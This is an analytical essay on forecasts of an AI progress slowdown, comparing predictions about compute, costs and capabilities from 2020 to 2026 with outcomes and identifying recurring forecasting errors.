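*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published the *AI 2027* scenario, treats slower compute growth as one of several factors affecting the trend. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to do all of a leading developer's coding. It then simulates how quickly developers would reach that level, drawing different values for the uncertain quantities in each run.

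Slower growth in compute, labour or data bends the trend downwards in these simulations. Automated research bends it upwards, since better AI adds research labour. The trend can also steepen by itself if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The project argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. Whitfill and colleagues leave out both upward effects.

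Compute matters in the AI Futures Model because experiments need it. As AI takes over more of the coding, further improvements in coding help less, since researchers are waiting for compute to test their ideas. Progress then depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. But in most simulations, most of the progress comes from software, so a slowdown in compute delays the milestones less than it would if progress slowed in proportion to compute.

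The model has no separate limit on data and assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Partly for this reason, Eli Lifland, one of its developers, forecasts full coding automation later than the model does, with a median of mid-2032 rather than late 2030.

Later updates brought the dates forward. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. By August, they were less confident in basing the forecast on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they wrote that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, and that forecasters disagree strongly about whether the trend should steepen. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

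After METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the project's most aggressive forecast had given this a chance of under 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect AI that can replace a leading developer's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Several of the methods behind that date extrapolate recent trends, including self-reported productivity gains and the share of research that Anthropic says Claude leads.

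The two models differ most in whether compute growth slows before or after AI automates research. If AI takes over research in 2027, slower compute growth after 2028 would come too late to delay the takeover, though it could still limit how quickly the automated researchers improve AI. If AI remains poor at judgements such as choosing a research direction, human researchers would still limit progress when compute growth slows, and delays as long as those Whitfill and colleagues calculate would be more likely.

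## Scoring earlier forecasts of a slowdown

Since at least 2020, people have predicted that deep learning would soon run short of money, chips or ideas. Capability has grown faster since then, but parts of those forecasts were right.

### Scoring inputs and capability separately

Most forecasts of a slowdown combine two claims: that an input such as training compute will grow more slowly, and that capability will therefore improve more slowly. A forecaster can be right about the input and wrong about the consequences, so each claim needs its own score. Both scores can use the same comparison:

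slowing ratio = ln(yearly growth after the forecast) / ln(yearly growth before it)

A ratio below 1 means growth slowed. If compute grew fourfold a year before the forecast and twofold a year afterwards, the ratio is 0.5. For an index that rises by points, the ratio is points per year after the forecast divided by points per year before it. The earlier growth rate should be the best measurement available now, which may differ from the rate the forecaster assumed.

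| Did the input slow? | Did capability slow? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both claims were right |
| Yes | No | The input claim was right, but something made up for the shortage |
| No | No | Both claims were wrong, but nobody has tested whether a shortage would slow capability |
| No | Yes | The capability claim was right for the wrong reason |

Two measurements help to score the forecasts made since 2022. The largest known training run grew from about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's PaLM in April 2022 to 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is 3.8-fold growth a year, or a doubling every six months. Capability accelerated greatly, with a slowing ratio of 14/6, or 2.3, on Epoch AI's index, if the rate for models without reasoning training is used as the earlier rate.

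### The rising cost of accuracy

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues analysed 1,058 papers to find how much compute it took to reduce errors on standard tests. In theory, error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. If the number of parameters grows in step with the data, compute grows with the square of the data, so halving the error takes at least 16 times the compute.

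The measured cost was much higher. On ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, compute rose with roughly the 14th power of accuracy, based on the hardware that developers reported using. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would therefore take

(11.5/5)¹⁴ ≈ 10⁵

times as much compute, at a cost of about $100 billion. The table compares four of the team's projections with the best results in their 2022 revision.

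| Test | Error in 2020 | Target | Projected cost of target | Best error in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classifying images) | 11.5% | 5% | $10¹¹ | 9.0% |
| MS COCO (finding objects in images) | 46.7% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | 36.7% |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in text) | 6.5% | 2% | $10³⁵ | 5.4% |
| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | 53.6% |

The team did not expect anyone to pay these prices. They concluded that deep learning could not reach the targets on current trends, and that performance would stagnate unless researchers found ways to improve it without more compute. Their 2021 article *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* estimated that if recent gains continued, the ImageNet error would fall to 5% by 2025, but training such a system would emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

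The forecast about the ImageNet target was right. In May 2026, Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) listed a record accuracy of 91.0%, the same as in 2022. But by then the test had become a poor measure of progress. Peychev, Müller and colleagues explain in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that many of the test's labels are wrong or ambiguous. With corrected labels and scoring, the best models already exceed 95% accuracy.

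The cost projection did much worse on object detection. Within two years, the error had fallen from 46.7% to 36.7%, more than halfway to the 30% target. The 2020 analysis estimated that compute on this test rises with about the 50th power of 1/error, so the improvement should have taken (46.7/36.7)⁵⁰, or about 170,000, times as much compute. That would have been more than 10²⁸ FLOP, over ten times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Researchers must have made most of the gain in other ways, such as better methods.

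The team's own figures could have supported a more optimistic forecast. They estimated that three years of better methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute. If compute also grew fourfold a year, the 100,000-fold gap on ImageNet would close in

ln 10⁵ / ln(4 × 10^(1/3)) = 5.3 years

or near the end of 2025. Thompson and colleagues warned that this rate might not apply to the most accurate models. In any case, developers spent most of their extra compute on language models that generate text. The Thompson team's 2022 revision left these out because it covered only tests with exact right and wrong answers.

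The forecast by Thompson and colleagues therefore held for a narrow target but not for the wider field. They expected the cost of compute to force a choice between efficiency and stagnation, but developers improved efficiency and also paid for far more compute. GPT-6 Astra used about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020.

### The trend that would have cost a country's whole output

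In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the trend OpenAI had found, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 would use just over a million petaFLOPS-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). At about $450 per petaFLOPS-day on Google's cloud, it would cost more than $450 million. They then compared the cost of later runs with that of some very expensive public projects.

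| Cost of one training run | Date on the trend |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme (about $450 billion, at the same share of GDP) | October 2024 |
| The United States' entire GDP | June 2026 |

Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost of a training run would pass American GDP in May 2027, only eleven months later than without that improvement. The supply of chips would impose a similar limit. By December 2025, a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and a tenfold error in the chip count would move that date by only a year.

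Lohn and Musser were right to conclude that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, while the trend implied 20,000. By September 2026, the trend would have reached about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 9,000 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. At Lohn and Musser's prices, Astra's training compute would have cost $4.9 billion, more than the National Ignition Facility but less than the search for the Higgs boson.

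Whether this counts as a slowdown depends on the starting rate. The later growth of 3.8-fold a year gives a slowing ratio of 0.55 relative to the 3.4-month doubling, but 0.96, or almost no slowdown, relative to the six-month doubling in Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*.

Lohn and Musser expected better algorithms and hardware to keep improving AI capabilities, but probably not fast enough to make up for slower growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute needed to match AlexNet's image recognition fell 25-fold, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. They thought developers would shift effort from huge general models to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took only a few weeks to train on 16 of Google's chips.

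General models continued to lead, and capability growth sped up. But compute kept growing at close to its earlier measured rate, so this outcome is weak evidence against their view that algorithms could not replace compute. Testing that view would require a period in which compute became scarce.

### Beginner's gains and S-curves

In a 2022 forum post, a doctoral student in machine learning compared AI to a new weightlifter. Beginners make quick "noob gains" while they learn the exercises, and then progress becomes harder. The student argued that AI had used up its noob gains. Graphics chips, easier software, the transformer and ways to split a model across many chips had together made much larger models possible, and all of these advances dated from 2018 or earlier.

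The largest models then cost around $10 million to train. The student wrote that developers had made models a thousand times larger in the previous four years but could not do so again, because nobody was willing to spend billions. The student also agreed with a reader's summary that PaLM was about as large as models would get for the foreseeable future.

Compute for the largest known training run has grown about 380-fold since PaLM, so the thousandfold limit has held for compute, but PaLM was nowhere near the maximum. The student also expected less growth in the most studied areas and more in specialised uses. Instead, models improved greatly at language, programming and mathematics. Another reader had objected that if AI had achieved so much with few fundamental advances, a single new one might allow several more years of progress. Training models to reason has had this kind of effect since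 2024.

Brian Chau made a related argument in a 2023 series on diminishing returns in machine learning. He expected each source of progress to follow an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a plateau. The first part of the series covers hardware. Programmers had greatly sped up training by writing low-level code for the operations that neural networks use most. Chau compared the older, general-purpose code to a power station that runs a giant flashlight pointed at solar panels. Connecting the station directly to the grid saves a lot of energy, but engineers can do it only once.

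Chau also cited SemiAnalysis's estimates that training a dense model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million, and one with ten trillion about $30 billion. The cost rises a hundredfold because the larger model also needs ten times as much text. Chau concluded that AI progress was slowing or close to slowing, that economists should assume capabilities near those of 2023, and that AI able to do nearly all valuable work had less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2043.

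The prediction for 2043 is still open, but the one about capabilities has failed. At 20 tokens per parameter, the two models would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used eight times the smaller amount. No known run has reached the larger amount, but Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in about ten and a half months. Nesov estimates that the system at Abilene cost $22 billion to $28 billion, so developers are now willing to pay close to the price Chau treated as an obstacle.

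Individual S-curves can flatten without slowing overall progress if new ones start often enough. Chau accepted that this was possible but thought it unlikely. One reader had also expected a slowdown but admitted that more optimistic forecasters had been more accurate. The reader suggested that AI programming assistants could speed up work on low-level code and algorithms. By 2026, AI agents were doing a considerable share of this work at the leading companies.

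### The "wall" of late 2024

By late 2024, developers of language models already knew that each further increase in compute would bring a smaller gain. When news organisations reported that new, larger models were improving less than their predecessors had, many readers concluded that AI was "hitting a wall". Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that the phrase should mean results worse than the known scaling laws predict. In a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024), Gwern added that developers had measured these returns extensively and used them to design their models.

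A smaller increase in compute can also make progress look slower. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Under the Chinchilla formula, an increase of that size removes about 52% of the reducible loss, while a tenfold increase removes about 33%. A successor to GPT-4 with ten times the compute would therefore have seemed disappointing even if it had performed as the formula predicted. Outsiders could not check whether the models in the news reports had done so because the developers had not published the necessary figures.

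Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted a narrow version of the claim in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted that December. He agreed that larger models were gaining less on difficult tests than earlier ones had. But developers had also started to use more compute after training, while the model worked on an answer, so he thought scaling was continuing and might have sped up.

Some critics doubted that this new use of compute could replace the old one. Marcus, in *A new AI scaling law shell game*, objected that people could make precise predictions from the original scaling laws but could expect only some improvement from the new kind of scaling. He guessed that OpenAI's o1 would work best in areas such as mathematics, where developers can produce plenty of reliable synthetic data. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* pointed out that OpenAI's chart of o1's performance left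 out the actual amounts of compute. It also argued that a system that outperformed experts but cost $1 billion for a day's work could not start an explosion in capabilities.

The narrow claim about pretraining was probably right. OpenAI's long reliance on GPT-4o suggests that the company found better uses for its compute than pretraining a larger model. The broader claim was wrong, since the capability index began rising faster just as the reports appeared. Marcus's expectation of uneven gains has proved more accurate. In late 2026, METR still found models much weaker at tasks that need judgement than at tasks that a program can check.

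### Where the optimists overshot

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious.

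| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
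| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The mathematical problem was one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Todd's score was (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86, much worse than the 0.25 he would have received for a forecast of 50%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted this progress in mathematics, a forecast Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

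Todd's claims about inputs were more accurate. In March 2025, Todd expected pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents to keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. The numerical forecasts were too low partly because Todd often chose a midpoint between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. Todd also underestimated how much progress small improvements at the bottom of a scale represented. If scores double at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

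The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, mostly expected progress slightly too early. Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario was also somewhat early, since events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

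Some famous predictions missed by much more. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven, of which five had been settled by September. Only one was correct, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
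- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, so their 20% success rate is weak evidence about optimists in general. But three of the four failed predictions were about work, where change depends on employers as well as what AI can do. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

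Optimists have also overestimated inputs. A forecast that the 3.4-month doubling would continue was too high by a factor of about 9,000 by 2026. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), TechCrunch reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Whitfill and colleagues had based their compute forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, so lower revenue could bring forward the slowdown they projected for after 2028.

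Todd's review covers a period of unusually fast progress, which favours anyone who expected acceleration. The same forecasters could do badly when an important input runs short.

### Four recurring errors

Some earlier forecasts erred by holding a ratio fixed when it was changing. Thompson and colleagues extrapolated from the compute that existing methods needed for each level of accuracy, although those methods were improving. Lohn and Musser assumed that GPT-4 would have a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 and need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later, after using about half that much compute. Early forecasts of a text shortage underestimated how much of the web developers could use. A forecast may contain this error if it assumes that one quantity grows exponentially while another keeps its value from a single year. Checking how much the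 fixed quantity changed over the previous five years usually reveals the error.

**Overlooking a new use of compute.** The student who wrote about beginner's gains considered only larger models, and readers of the late-2024 news reports considered only pretraining. Developers then moved compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A forecaster can suspect this error when a developer's total R&D compute grows much faster than the part included in the forecast. In 2025 and 2026, for example, spending on compute grew much faster than the largest known training runs.

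Some forecasts mistook a high price for a limit on spending. The student thought nobody would spend billions on training, and Chau treated $30 billion as an obstacle. Such arguments typically cite a shocking price without estimating what the buyer could earn. A country's GDP is a much firmer limit on spending than the cost of an old physics project. Epoch AI's 2024 study avoided this error by separating what developers could build from what investors would fund.

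Some forecasts of a slowdown confused one part of AI with the whole field. ImageNet scores stopped rising while other abilities improved quickly, and smaller gains from pretraining did not stop overall progress. Optimists make the same mistake when they treat a high score on a mathematics test as proof that AI can do a mathematician's whole job. A forecast is suspect if it draws a conclusion about AI in general from one test or training stage. A test is especially misleading if most researchers have stopped working on it, or if wrong labels account for many of the remaining errors.

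### Why failed forecasts don't rule out a slowdown

These failures do not show that AI has no limits. Even if a severe slowdown begins in 2030, every forecast that put it earlier will have been wrong, so we should expect a long list of failed forecasts whether the slowdown is close or far away.

The record also contains little evidence about real shortages, because total compute kept growing quickly. Developers avoided a slowdown partly through methods that will not work again on the same scale, such as scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing. Anyone who dismisses a new warning because the old ones failed should be able to name the input or method that will provide the next increase.

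Lohn and Musser's argument still works with a slower growth rate. If a frontier training system costs $25 billion in 2026 and the cost keeps growing 2.35-fold a year, it will reach $30 trillion, roughly the GDP of the United States, after

ln(30,000/25) / ln 2.35 = 8.3 years

or around 2035. The correct growth rate moves their date by about nine years, but growth in spending still has to slow before then.
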